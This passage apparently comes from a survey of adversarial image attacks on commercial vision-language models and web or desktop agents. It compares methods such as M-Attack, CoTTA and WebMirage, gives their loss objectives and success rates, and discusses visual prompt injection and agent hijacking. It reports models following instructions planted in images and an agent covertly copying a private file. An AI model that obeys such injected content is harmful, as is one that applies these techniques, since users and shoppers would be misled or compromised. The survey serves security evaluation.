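Wang and colleagues' method, PRAF-Attack, matches the target first in coarse outline and then in detail. They start at 0.5 and identify each Claude and Gemini model only by series and number.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
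| 0.5 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 69.2 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 70.2 |
| 0.6 | 81.4 | 40.8 | 51.4 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 50.5 |
| 0.7 | 73.7 | 31.8 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| 0.8 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 25.5 |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

A threshold of 0.9 is probably too strict, since a model's descriptions of the same picture on two occasions might not always score that high. At 0.7, where the descriptions being compared should share a subject and core meaning, both attacks still succeed on roughly 30% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and 40% to 60% with the Claude models. So the attacks clearly work, but their success rates are much lower than those reported at 0.3.

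As another check, Zhao and colleagues count how many of the human-written keywords for each target picture the model's answer matches. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, while the model's answers matched at least half the keywords for 88% of pictures and all of them for 48%. On GPT-6 Astra, the success rate was 60%, and the answers matched at least half the keywords for 50% of pictures and all of them for 20%.

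### Do the rankings hold?

Wang and colleagues' results support one defense of these benchmarks, that the exact threshold matters little because the better attack stays better at any threshold. PRAF-Attack had the highest success rate on every commercial model at every threshold, and its relative lead grew as the test became stricter. On GPT-4o, its success rate was 92.5% at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 87.9% for the next-best attack. At 0.9, the rates were 20.6% and 11.0%.

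The attacks also rank in nearly the same order at all four of Yuan and colleagues' thresholds. They report no change in order, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash, M-Attack-V2 overtakes FRA-Attack at 0.7, by 48.6% to 45.5%. Checking the answers for keywords reveals a larger gap between M-Attack and the pure-transfer version of VISTA. On GPT-5, their success rates are similar at a threshold of 0.3, at 96% and 93%, but M-Attack's answers matched at least two of the three keywords for 63% of pictures, compared with 35% for VISTA's.

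The ranking of the target models is less stable. FRA-Attack does better on Gemini 3 Flash than on GPT-5.2 by 12 points at a threshold of 0.3, but slightly worse at 0.7. Claims about which company's assistant is safest can therefore depend on the threshold. Even a perfectly stable ranking of attacks would not show whether the best one works on 94% of pictures or 12%, which is what matters to someone relying on the assistant.

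### Why papers disagree about Claude

The same attack, M-Attack, has produced very different results on Claude.

| Source | Claude model | Pairs of pictures | Threshold | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 80.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 77.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 42.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.6 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 44.2 |
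| *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* | Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 85 |

Differences between model versions explain some of the spread, since M-Attack reached only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. They can't easily explain the gap between 77% and 9%, because both papers name Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 9% looks like the outlier, because Jia and colleagues and Yuan's team both measured about 42% on Sonnet 4.6 at the stricter threshold of 0.5, and any picture that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3.

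Both papers took their original and target pictures from the same two public collections, gave the model the same prompt ("Describe this image") and used the same perturbation budget, so these factors don't explain the gap either. The gap is also too large to be chance, even with 100 pictures. The judge is an unlikely cause too. In the VISTA paper, three people checked 300 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their majority view agreed with the judge on 93.7% of all the answers and 92% of Claude's.

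The choice of surrogates is a more promising explanation. Yuan and colleagues built their M-Attack images on the usual three CLIP encoders. The VISTA paper describes an ensemble of eight encoders and lists M-Attack's surrogates only as "Ensemble", so its M-Attack images may have been built on all eight. Most of the eight divide pictures into small patches, and the images Zhao and colleagues built on small-patch encoders worked on GPT and Gemini models but mostly failed on Claude 3.7. M-Attack's results in the VISTA paper follow the same pattern, with success rates of 96% on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

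Yuan and colleagues' tests confirm that the choice of surrogate encoders strongly affects attacks on the newer Claude models. When they replaced the three encoders with CLIP-B/16 alone, M-Attack's success rate on Claude fell from 49.2% to 1% at a threshold of 0.5. But it also fell to 2% on GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so this test doesn't show that Claude is unusual in this respect.

One result from the VISTA paper counts against the patch-size explanation. VISTA gives extra weight to encoders with large patches, yet removing its weighting rule lowered its success rate on Claude only from 70% to 56%. Removing the search for important regions lowered it to 19%. The two teams' requests may also have reached different versions of Claude, or their images may have been processed differently on the way. The teams could check this by exchanging their saved images and sending both sets to the same model.

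### How much depends on the test setup

Two studies can report nearly the same success rates when their setups are similar. At a threshold of 0.5 on GPT-5.4, Yuan's team measured 23.4% for M-Attack and 37.9% for M-Attack-V2, and Wang's team measured 23.0% and 36.9%. The M-Attack-V2 rates are close even though Yuan's team turned off the extra target pictures and used one fewer encoder.

At 0.7, however, Yuan's team measured 21.8% for M-Attack-V2 and Wang's team measured 13.7%. Wang's team asked the model for one sentence of at most 20 words, while Yuan's set no length limit. Short answers may leave out details that would have raised the score, but the two judges may also have differed.

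The teams' results differ much more for AdvDiffVLM, an attack that alters pictures with an image-generating model. Yuan and colleagues found that it succeeded at most 1% of the time on the Claude 4.6 models, while Wang and colleagues reported 30.4%. Yuan's team set the same limit for every attack on how much it could change a picture, whereas Wang's ran AdvDiffVLM with its own procedure, which left visible flaws in the pictures. That probably accounts for much of the difference.

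The wording of the request seems to matter less when it still asks for a description. The VISTA paper tested four versions, including one that asked for detail and another for a concise answer. Success rates at 0.3 changed by at most three percentage points on each of the three commercial models. None of the four versions resembled a question a customer would ask about a kettle.

### What 100 pictures can show

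Many of these results come from only 100 pairs of pictures. The VISTA paper gives a 95% Wilson interval for its main results, which is a range of plausible values for the success rate on similar pictures:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of pictures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For VISTA's 70% on Claude, p is 0.70 and n is 100. The numerator is then 0.719 ± 0.092 and the denominator is 1.038, which gives a range from 60.4% to 78.1%. With 1,000 pictures, the same rate would range from about 67% to 73%.

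A difference of a few percentage points between two attacks therefore means little when each is tested on 100 pictures. VISTA's 97% on GPT-5 and M-Attack's 96% are indistinguishable, as the VISTA paper acknowledges. VISTA's 70% on Claude is clearly higher than M-Attack's 9%, although that comparison is reliable only if the 9% figure is.

A small set can also happen to contain easy pictures. On the 100 pairs that Wang and colleagues used for their smaller experiments, PRAF-Attack's success rate was 69% on GPT-5.4, 76% on Claude 4.6 and 76% on Gemini 3.1. On all 1,000 pairs, the rates were 60.8%, 69.2% and 70.2%. This pattern is consistent with the 100 pairs being easier, which would raise the rates for all three models because they saw the same pictures. Testing more models on those 100 pairs wouldn't correct for this.

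The interval covers only variation from the choice of pictures, and commercial models add other variation. Zhao and colleagues queried the newest ones with their default sampling, under which a model can describe the same picture differently each time. On GPT-6 Luna, M-Attack-V2's success rate ranged from 58% to 80% as the team varied two of its settings, with no consistent trend. M-Attack's rate on Luna ranged from 21% to 41% in a test of one other setting. The paper's main comparison puts M-Attack at 24%, near the bottom of its range, and M-Attack-V2 at 76%, near the top of its range. M-Attack-V2 is still better, but the gap may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

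Companies also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Zhao and colleagues warn that their success rates may shift for later versions. They identify one of their targets, o3, by a dated version number, which makes a repeat test easier to interpret. A label such as "Claude 4.6" doesn't even distinguish Opus from Sonnet. If researchers saved their images and the models' full answers, others could at least rescore those answers with a different judge, even after the model is no longer available.

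### Would people notice?

The success rates don't measure whether a person can see that a picture was altered. In Zhao and colleagues' human study, described earlier, participants recognized 42% of the altered pictures as altered at the usual budget. The team concludes that M-Attack-V2's pictures look about as natural as M-Attack's, but calls the study small.

The success rates would be considerably lower if they counted only pictures whose changes people don't notice. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra at a threshold of 0.3. If people are equally likely to notice the changes in successful and unsuccessful pictures, about 35% of all pictures would both fool the model and go unnoticed by an alert viewer. The true figure could be lower, because the pictures that fool a model may also have the most visible traces of the target.

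The attacks work less often when the changes to the image are fainter. With half the usual budget, the version of VISTA that queries its target succeeded on 82% of pictures with GPT-5 and 46% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but on at most 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. FRA-Attack's average success rate on three commercial models, at a threshold of 0.5, fell from 60.0% to 28.3% with half the budget and to 4.0% with a quarter. These tests change either the budget or the threshold, not both. Success would probably be rarer still with a smaller budget and a stricter threshold.

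## Can a transferred image make a commercial assistant say a chosen sentence?

The encoder attacks in the last two sections can make an assistant mistake a steel kettle for a copper one. A seller who wants the assistant to send customers to a particular website needs more control, because the reply has to contain certain words. The best evidence that a transferred image can put chosen words in a reply comes from CoTTA, Ding and colleagues' method, which combines faint writing with an optimized perturbation. CoTTA often gets a short phrase into the replies of GPT and Gemini models, but it is much less clear that those models were following an instruction.

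### Why a sentence is harder to target than a scene

An encoder attack needs a target picture, and no natural photograph conveys an instruction such as "search for this website". Using a picture of someone typing at a laptop as the target would at best produce a description of that scene.

The attacker could instead match the altered picture to the sentence itself, since CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder. But a modality gap remains even between these two encoders' outputs, so an attack can raise the similarity score without conveying the sentence's meaning to another model. Agent-Attack, an earlier method that works this way, got the chosen sentence into at most 7% of replies from any of the four commercial models that Ding and colleagues tested.

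Text targets can work when the text describes something visible. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes an image built to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking". When the researchers gave the image to Grok 4.2 and asked for a new picture based on it, Grok produced one of Musk smoking. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly describe what is in a picture, so its training data probably included many photographs that match a description like this one and few that match a command.

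The remaining option is to use a picture of the sentence as the target, such as white letters on a black background. CLIP's image encoder responds to writing as well as to objects, so the picture's vector depends partly on what the words say, and the attacker can again match one picture to another. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which normally aim at photographs, did far better than Agent-Attack when Ding's team gave them a target of this kind. However, the model may interpret the attack image as a picture with words in it rather than as an instruction.

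### How CoTTA works

CoTTA first prints the target sentence across the middle of the photograph. Each pixel inside a letter changes by the maximum allowed, 16 steps out of 255. The search then adjusts the size and angle of the writing. On its own, the writing has little effect on the model's answer unless the user asks whether the picture contains text.

The perturbation's job is to make the words harder for the model to overlook. The team optimizes it on the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack:

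maximize over δ: cos( E(x′), E(g) ) + cos( E(x′), T(t) ) + meanₚ cos( Eₚ(x′), Eₚ(g) )

Here x′ is the photograph with the writing and the perturbation added, g is the picture of the sentence, and t is the sentence as text. E and T are the image and text encoders, and Eₚ gives the vector for a single patch p. The search moves the photograph's vectors, for the whole image and for each patch, towards those of the picture of the sentence. It also moves the whole-image vector towards the sentence's text vector, switching between paraphrases of t so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. The writing and the perturbation together stay within the budget.

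The target picture changes during the search too. It starts as plain letters, and small adjustments then improve a second score:

maximize over g: a·cos( E(g), T(t) ) − b·cos( E(g), E(x′) )

The constants a and b weight the two parts. Raising the first similarity brings the picture of the words closer to the text vector, which narrows the image-text gap. Lowering the second keeps the target far enough from the altered photograph to keep guiding the search.

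### What CoTTA achieved

The team ran two tests with 100 pictures each. In the captioning test, the user wanted a description, but the attacker wanted a recommendation such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). In the question-answering test, the user asked a science question about a picture, but the attacker wanted the answer "None of the above". The table gives success rates in percent under the team's strict criterion, which is based on comparing the reply with the target sentence.

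| Task | Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | Agent-Attack | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Captioning | M-Attack | 32 | 29 | 65 | 6 |
| Captioning | FOA-Attack | 42 | 22 | 69 | 3 |
| Captioning | CoTTA | 74 | 53 | 81 | 7 |
| Questions | Agent-Attack | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Questions | M-Attack | 49 | 11 | 39 | 0 |
| Questions | FOA-Attack | 53 | 12 | 42 | 0 |
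| Questions | CoTTA | 82 | 58 | 79 | 2 |

Two older methods, AttackVLM and AnyAttack, never exceeded a 3% success rate on either task. CoTTA's lead is largest on GPT-5, where it succeeded at question answering about five times as often as FOA-Attack.

All the attacks failed on Claude 4.5, and with 100 pictures the difference between 7% and 6% is too small to be meaningful. Newer Claude models may be less resistant, since M-Attack did much better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most later tests. The CoTTA results include no Claude model after 4.5, and the GPT and Gemini models in the table are also several generations old.

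In a repeat of the strict test on 1,000 pictures, which did not include Claude, CoTTA reached 64.7% on GPT-4o, 54.4% on GPT-5 and 73.2% on Gemini 2.5. FOA-Attack reached 41.3%, 22.8% and 58.4%. CoTTA's lead is therefore solid, although its rates on GPT-4o and Gemini were eight or nine points lower than in the smaller test.

The team also removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on GPT-4o. A judging model scored, from 0 to 1, how similar each reply was to the target sentence.

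| Version of CoTTA | Success (%) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74 | 0.339 |
| No faint writing | 54 | 0.202 |
| No matching to the text vector | 70 | 0.348 |
| No matching to the picture of the sentence | 22 | 0.081 |
| Target picture stays fixed | 68 | 0.351 |

The picture of the sentence matters by far the most. Matching the text vector added only four points, which could be chance with 100 pictures, and average similarity was slightly higher without it. So CoTTA seems to avoid the gap between images and text more than it closes it.

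The second row is the best evidence of real transfer. Even with no printed words in the image, a perturbation built on open encoders made GPT-4o include something close to the target in 54% of its replies. The perturbation may itself contain rough letters, though, since M-Attack's perturbations also form recognizable shapes.

### Reading aloud or obeying?

Ding and colleagues describe their strict criterion as requiring the exact target sentence, but in practice they count any reply with a similarity score above 0.3. Their averages show how much difference this makes. Let m be the average score over all pictures, r the success rate, and q the share of replies that match the sentence exactly. If an exact match scores 1 and every other success scores at least 0.3, then:

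m ≥ q + 0.3(r − q), so q ≤ (m − 0.3r) / 0.7

For GPT-4o in the 1,000-picture test, m is 0.315 and r is 0.647, so q is at most 17%. The same calculation gives at most 12% for GPT-5 and 13% for Gemini 2.5. In most of the captioning successes, therefore, the reply must have only partly resembled the sentence.

A likely example is a caption that mentions the words along with everything else in the picture. Results on the team's looser criterion also suggest this kind of reply. That criterion compares each reply with the model's own caption for the picture of the sentence, along the lines of "The image displays the text…". CoTTA's replies scored higher against that caption than against the bare sentence on all four models, for instance 0.442 against 0.339 on GPT-4o, though some of this difference could come from phrases that all captions share. A model that reports the writing in a picture is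 doing what its user asked. The kettle seller's customer would then learn that the photograph has a web address written on it, which could work as an advertisement but might also make them suspicious.

The question-answering results are stronger evidence of control. The user hadn't asked for a description. CoTTA's average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.820 and its success rate was 82%, so every success must have been almost word for word. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 show the same pattern.

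The chosen phrase weakens this result. "None of the above" is a natural answer to a multiple-choice question, especially if the picture no longer seems to match the question. General damage to the picture can't be the whole explanation, because the weak attacks almost never produced this answer. But a strong perturbation that makes a diagram look like a page of writing might lead a model to reject every option without reading any instruction. Testing an equally strong perturbation aimed at different words would help separate these explanations, as would testing a target sentence that nobody would give as an answer.

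Both targets are also only a few words long. A web address has to be correct to the last letter, and a similarity score doesn't measure that. The models had no tools either, so a successful image could only make them produce text.

*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) separates reading from compliance more clearly, though for jailbreaks. Balakrishnan and Mendapara started with pictures of harmful written requests that were too degraded to work on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then added perturbations, built on open encoders, that moved each picture closer to the meaning of its text. With very small writing, GPT-4o failures caused by unreadable text fell from 35 out of 50 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one request succeeded. With heavily blurred writing, Claude's compliance rose from 0% to 28%.

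The starting rates were zero because of how the team selected the 50 requests, and the team used twice the usual perturbation budget. Still, the experiment shows that a transferred perturbation can help a commercial model read words it would otherwise miss, and that a request can fail even when it is readable. The seller's text looks harmless, so it would be less likely to trigger a refusal.

An attacker may only need to make the model repeat a piece of text, which can do harm if other software acts on the output. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes written injections that spell out the exact reply the attacker wants instead of setting the model a new task. In a test where the attacker wanted the model to call a software tool, this raised the average first-attempt success rate from 8.7% to 31.7%.

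### Ordinary writing as a comparison

If the attack works by showing the model words, the seller could write on the photograph instead of using surrogate models. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, compared the two approaches on LLaVA-Next-72B, a large open model. The model had to pick the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. The first approach added faint writing that told the model to give that answer. The second added perturbations computed on a smaller LLaVA model or on the image encoder that the two models share. The table gives the percentage of 500 pictures for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

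| Budget | Faint writing (best version) | Transferred perturbation (best version) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| 16/255 | 65.4 | 11.8 |
| 32/255 | 76.6 | 12.6 |

Even the figures in the last column overstate what an outside attacker could achieve, because Zhu applied those perturbations after the model's own resizing step, which an outsider can't do. When Zhu altered the original pictures instead, no perturbation succeeded more than 5.4% of the time. Without any attack, the model was wrong 9% of the time, so it would choose a given wrong answer about 3% of the time if its errors were evenly spread. However, Zhu's perturbations are weak by current standards because they were made without the random crops and varied encoders that made later attacks transfer. This comparison therefore doesn't show that faint writing would beat M-Attack-V2 or CoTTA.

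Before the main experiment, Zhu tried visible instructions on a picture of a tiger. All the models could read the words, but those with up to 32 billion parameters ignored an instruction to say hello instead of describing the picture. LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models followed it, and only the GPT-4 models also followed an instruction to pretend that the tiger was a cat. The demonstration used only one picture, but it agrees with Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2023 finding that printed instructions had no effect on two small open models. Among models of that period, the more capable ones were more likely to follow instructions printed in an image.

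Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, tested how well GPT-4-turbo follows instructions written in an image when the attacker tries to hide them. The instruction was to output "XXX" and nothing else. Written in bright purple letters, the 12 wordings worked between 73% and 100% of the time. The success rate fell to zero as the letters got smaller.

The team then coloured the letters to blend into their background. The version that best balanced concealment and success worked 64% of the time when the wording also named the objects in the picture and told the model to ignore them, and 41% of the time when it didn't. Blending each pixel separately hid the words best, but never worked more than 10% of the time. The 64% is the best result from several settings, on one model that is now old.

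The setup also favoured the attacker. The team sent GPT-4-turbo the picture with no accompanying text, so the model might reasonably have treated the words in the picture as its user's request. The kettle seller's words, by contrast, would have to compete with the customer's question.

More recent models are also vulnerable to hidden writing, according to the security company DeepKeep. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that DeepKeep's images worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The report gives no success rates, so it shows at most that such attacks can succeed.

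### When the user has a question of their own

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels*, ran a test much closer to the seller's situation. They gave six recent models a document, a user's question about it, and a system prompt saying that the document was untrusted. The document contained an attacker's command and was supplied either as text or as page images. One command was to add a marker after the answer. Another was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, which amounts to making the assistant say a chosen sentence. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model carried out each command.

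| Model | Add a marker: text | Add a marker: image | Replace the answer: text | Replace the answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 | 5.01 | 98.73 | 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 | 0.00 | 29.53 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 | 47.27 | 30.57 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 | 4.48 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 | 0.61 | 3.60 | 0.00 |

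Five of the six models almost never replaced their answer because of words in an image, even though the words weren't hidden. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. This reverses the pattern in Zhu's test, where only the larger models followed the instructions. It seems that older models were limited by their ability to follow written instructions, while for newer ones it matters more whether the developer has trained the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. The study doesn't settle the effect of size alone, since its commercial models are mostly small, inexpensive versions.

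The failures occurred even though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could read most of the commands. When the team asked it to copy out the replacement commands from the images, it did so correctly 95.56% of the time, but it carried out none of them. It copied out 91.11% of the marker commands and carried out 37.78%. When the user gave permission to follow instructions in the document, Gemini added the marker or changed the format every time, even though the page was the same, so it had evidently been reading these commands but not following them without permission.

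These results limit what we can conclude from CoTTA's captioning scores, because a perturbation that makes faint writing as clear to the model as ordinary print only gets the attacker to where these tests start. But CoTTA's users didn't warn the model about untrusted content, and many real users wouldn't either, so the rates in an ordinary chat could be higher than those in the table.

An attacker can also do better by trying several wordings. Liu and colleagues tried eight per document and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. By that measure, Gemini lost most of its resistance to commands in images to add markers, but not its resistance to commands to replace answers. For Qwen, the most effective replacement commands repeated the user's question, which the seller can't know in advance.

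Because Qwen's weights are public, the team could also examine how the model carries a command internally. A text command stays in its own tokens, and when the team stopped the rest of the model from attending to them, the success rate for adding markers fell from 90.63% to zero. When the command was in an image, blocking the patches that contained it lowered the rate only from 53.13% to 46.88%, because the image encoder had already spread the command to other parts of the page. The team had to block the whole page to stop the command from working.

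### Images that slant the answer

A seller might prefer an image that changes the tone of every answer over one that forces a fixed sentence. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the hidden content of such an image a "meta-instruction". The assistant still answers the customer's question about the kettle, but enthusiastically or with a link at the end.

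The team built one by having ChatGPT write many questions about a picture and answer them with the desired slant. It then ran a whole-model attack with these answers as the target text. Training the image on many different answers keeps it from forcing one fixed reply, so the model's answers stay relevant to the picture.

On the models used to build them, these images sometimes worked better than a typed instruction. They got an exact web address into 22% of MiniGPT-4's answers, 25% of LLaVA's and 31% of InstructBLIP's, compared with 11%, 9% and 1% for the same request typed as text. The limit on pixel changes was 32/255, twice the usual one.

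The team tested transfer only for positive, negative and neutral sentiment, using images built on one version of MiniGPT-4. The table gives the percentage of answers with the desired sentiment before and after the attack.

| Model tested | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (smaller Vicuna) | 15 → 32 | 12 → 43 | 73 → 86 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 26 → 44 | 5 → 35 | 69 → 86 |
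| LLaVA | 13 → 47 | 3 → 12 | 84 → 59 |
| InstructBLIP | 11 → 31 | 26 → 42 | 63 → 88 |
| GPT-4o | 28 → 23 | 5 → 6 | 67 → 83 |

The images clearly affected the other open models. On GPT-4o, positive answers became slightly rarer, and the share of negative ones barely changed. Only neutral answers, which GPT-4o already gave most of the time, became more common. The team also tried ten saved versions of each image and reported the most successful one. An attacker without feedback couldn't tell which version that was. The seller therefore has no reason, based on these results, to expect a warmer recommendation from a commercial assistant. The team didn't test whether images that produce web addresses transfer.

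Transfer between open models is still higher than most of the jailbreak studies found, probably because shifting a model's tone is easier than getting it to produce a harmful answer or an exact sentence.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, aim to change the task the model performs. Their method, CrossMPI, perturbs an image to make the attacker's answer likely. It also matches the model's internal vectors, in the middle layers that combine image and question, to those the model would compute for a different picture and question. Averaged over six open models and three datasets, it succeeded 66.36% of the time at a perturbation budget of 16/255, using the best surrogate for each target. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, it succeeded only 13% to 29% of the time.

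The test makes it hard to tell whether the model followed a new task or only misdescribed the picture. On two of the datasets, the attacker's task was to name the animal in a picture of a sheep or a cat, so an image could pass just by looking like that animal to the model. On those datasets, an older attack that only imitates the target picture succeeded about as often as CrossMPI against BLIP-2. The team reports no tests on commercial models.

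### Images that make a model decline

A refusal may be the easiest sentence to force, because models already refuse in many situations and any wording will do. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ImageProtector, a tool that alters a personal photo before its owner posts it, so that a VLM refuses to answer when a stranger asks where the photo was taken. A rival of the kettle seller could use the same technique to stop assistants from discussing the kettle, if the rival could alter its photo.

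ImageProtector is a whole-model attack that uses a refusal as the target text and optimizes the image over many possible questions. With a budget of 8/255, it made six open models refuse an average of 86% of questions about the picture when the image's owner had prepared it with only general questions, and 95% when the owner knew the exact question. A single image optimized against three models together produced refusal rates of 80% to 90% on those models.

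All these rates are for models whose weights the owner had. Shao and colleagues leave commercial models out of their study and say that reaching them would take different techniques, such as training surrogates. The images also seem too fragile to transfer easily. Adding a little random noise cut the refusal rate on LLaVA 1.5 from over 90% to almost zero, while the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 92% to about 80%.

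## Can a transferred image make an agent take an action?

An image that makes a chatbot repeat a web address produces only text. An agent is a VLM connected to software that carries out what the model writes, for instance by clicking on a web page or typing commands into a computer. With an agent, the kettle seller could get a sale instead of a recommendation. Altered images have made agents take real actions, but mostly when the attacker had the weights of the agent's model or a closely related one. Images built on other models have usually failed against agents that run on commercial models, and the partial successes seem to come from false descriptions rather than instructions.

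### From a screenshot to an action

An agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, and the VLM reads this along with the user's request and a record of earlier steps, then writes what to do next. A program called a parser looks in that text for a command in a fixed format, such as a click on item 3. The agent's software carries out the command, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe one round as:

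y = M(I ⊕ δ, b, h),  a = P(y),  E′ = T(E, a)

The VLM M takes the screenshot with the attacker's patch in it (I ⊕ δ), the user's request b and the history h, and writes the text y. The parser P turns y into an action a, and T gives the state of the computer after the action. An attacker can compute gradients through M but not through P or T, so they optimize the patch to make M write a particular command. The attack then depends on the parser accepting the command and the command working.

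The team measured how often this happens by building patches for 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder, and placing them on two kinds of web page. Agents built on five open models visited the pages while doing harmless tasks, for a total of 600 cases. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed each stage.

| Model behind the agent | Wrote the target text | Parser accepted the action | Computer changed as intended |
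|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All 600 cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command every time, but the command never took effect, typically because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page, and Aguvis often produced malformed commands. A test that checked only the text would have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable of the five, although it was the safest by the final measure.

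Parsers account for only part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. The team describes the first measurement as offline and took the second on live pages, where rendering, cropping and compression can also weaken the patch.

The team built each patch on the same model that it then attacked, so these figures don't measure transfer. Conditions favoured the attacker in other ways too. The patches could change each colour value by about 32 steps out of 255, twice the usual limit, and every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal and type something. In one successful case, the agent copied the file the attacker wanted and then went back to the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed.

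The attack also depended on the patch's exact position on the page. The patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training, but in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. This test counted only text, but an agent can hardly carry out a command that its model never outputs. A patch like this would be of little use to a seller, who can't choose where a shop displays a photograph.

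### Preparing an image for a changing page

An attacker who has the weights can overcome the position problem by training the image on many versions of the page. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, do this with a method called WebMirage. It targets agents that label the items on a page and have the model reply with a label. If the shop reorders its kettles, the seller's kettle might change from item 3 to item 7, and an image that makes the model write "click 3" would help a rival. During training, WebMirage therefore repeatedly rearranges the page, changes the neighbouring pictures, and updates the target label to match the seller's item.

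The method also ignores most of what the model writes. An agent's model often explains its choice, but the parser discards the explanation and keeps only the command. WebMirage's loss covers just the K tokens that determine the command:

L = −(1/K) Σₖ log p( yₖ | earlier text, page )

Here yₖ is the k-th of those tokens. Targeting them instead of the model's full answer cut the average target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 and raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

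Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the browser carried out the click the attacker wanted. They used 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, and in each task the agent had chosen a different item without the attack. On the public sites, the team swapped in the altered pictures only in its own browser, so no real shopper saw them. New page arrangements lowered the success rate by only about 2 to 8 percentage points. In complete runs with one agent, the agent chose the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%, so it rarely reversed its choice.

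Aichberger and colleagues found something similar with the desktop patches described earlier and with patches in social media posts. A patch built on one screenshot never worked on a different one. When the model always chose its most likely token, patches built on many requests and screenshots worked on new ones every time, and they worked 40% to 98% of the time when the agent used a different program to label the items on its screen. The researchers checked only the model's output, not what happened on the computer.

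### Moving to another model

Adversarial images evidently transfer to a new page much more easily than to a new model. Han and colleagues built WebMirage images on one open model and tested them, unchanged, on others. The last column of the table shows how much the image lowered the tested model's loss for the attacker's command.

| Image built on | Tested on | Attacker's click carried out (%) | Fall in loss (%) |
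|---|---|---|---|
| *Same family* | | | |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5 | 93 |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5 | 90 |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3 | 89 |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3 | 91 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | VILA | 82.0 | 78 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2 | 66 |
| *Different family* | | | |
| LLaVA 1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8 | 70 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6 | 46 |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA 1.6 | 15.0 | 43 |
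| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA 1.5 | 4.5 | 32 |

Between models in the same family, the attack succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time, which the team attributes to features that related models share. Across families, the rate was 4.5% to 23.8%, even though the image always made the attacker's command more likely. On OpenFlamingo, for example, the loss fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If this loss is averaged per token, as in WebMirage's objective, the typical probability of each token rose from about 27% to 68%.

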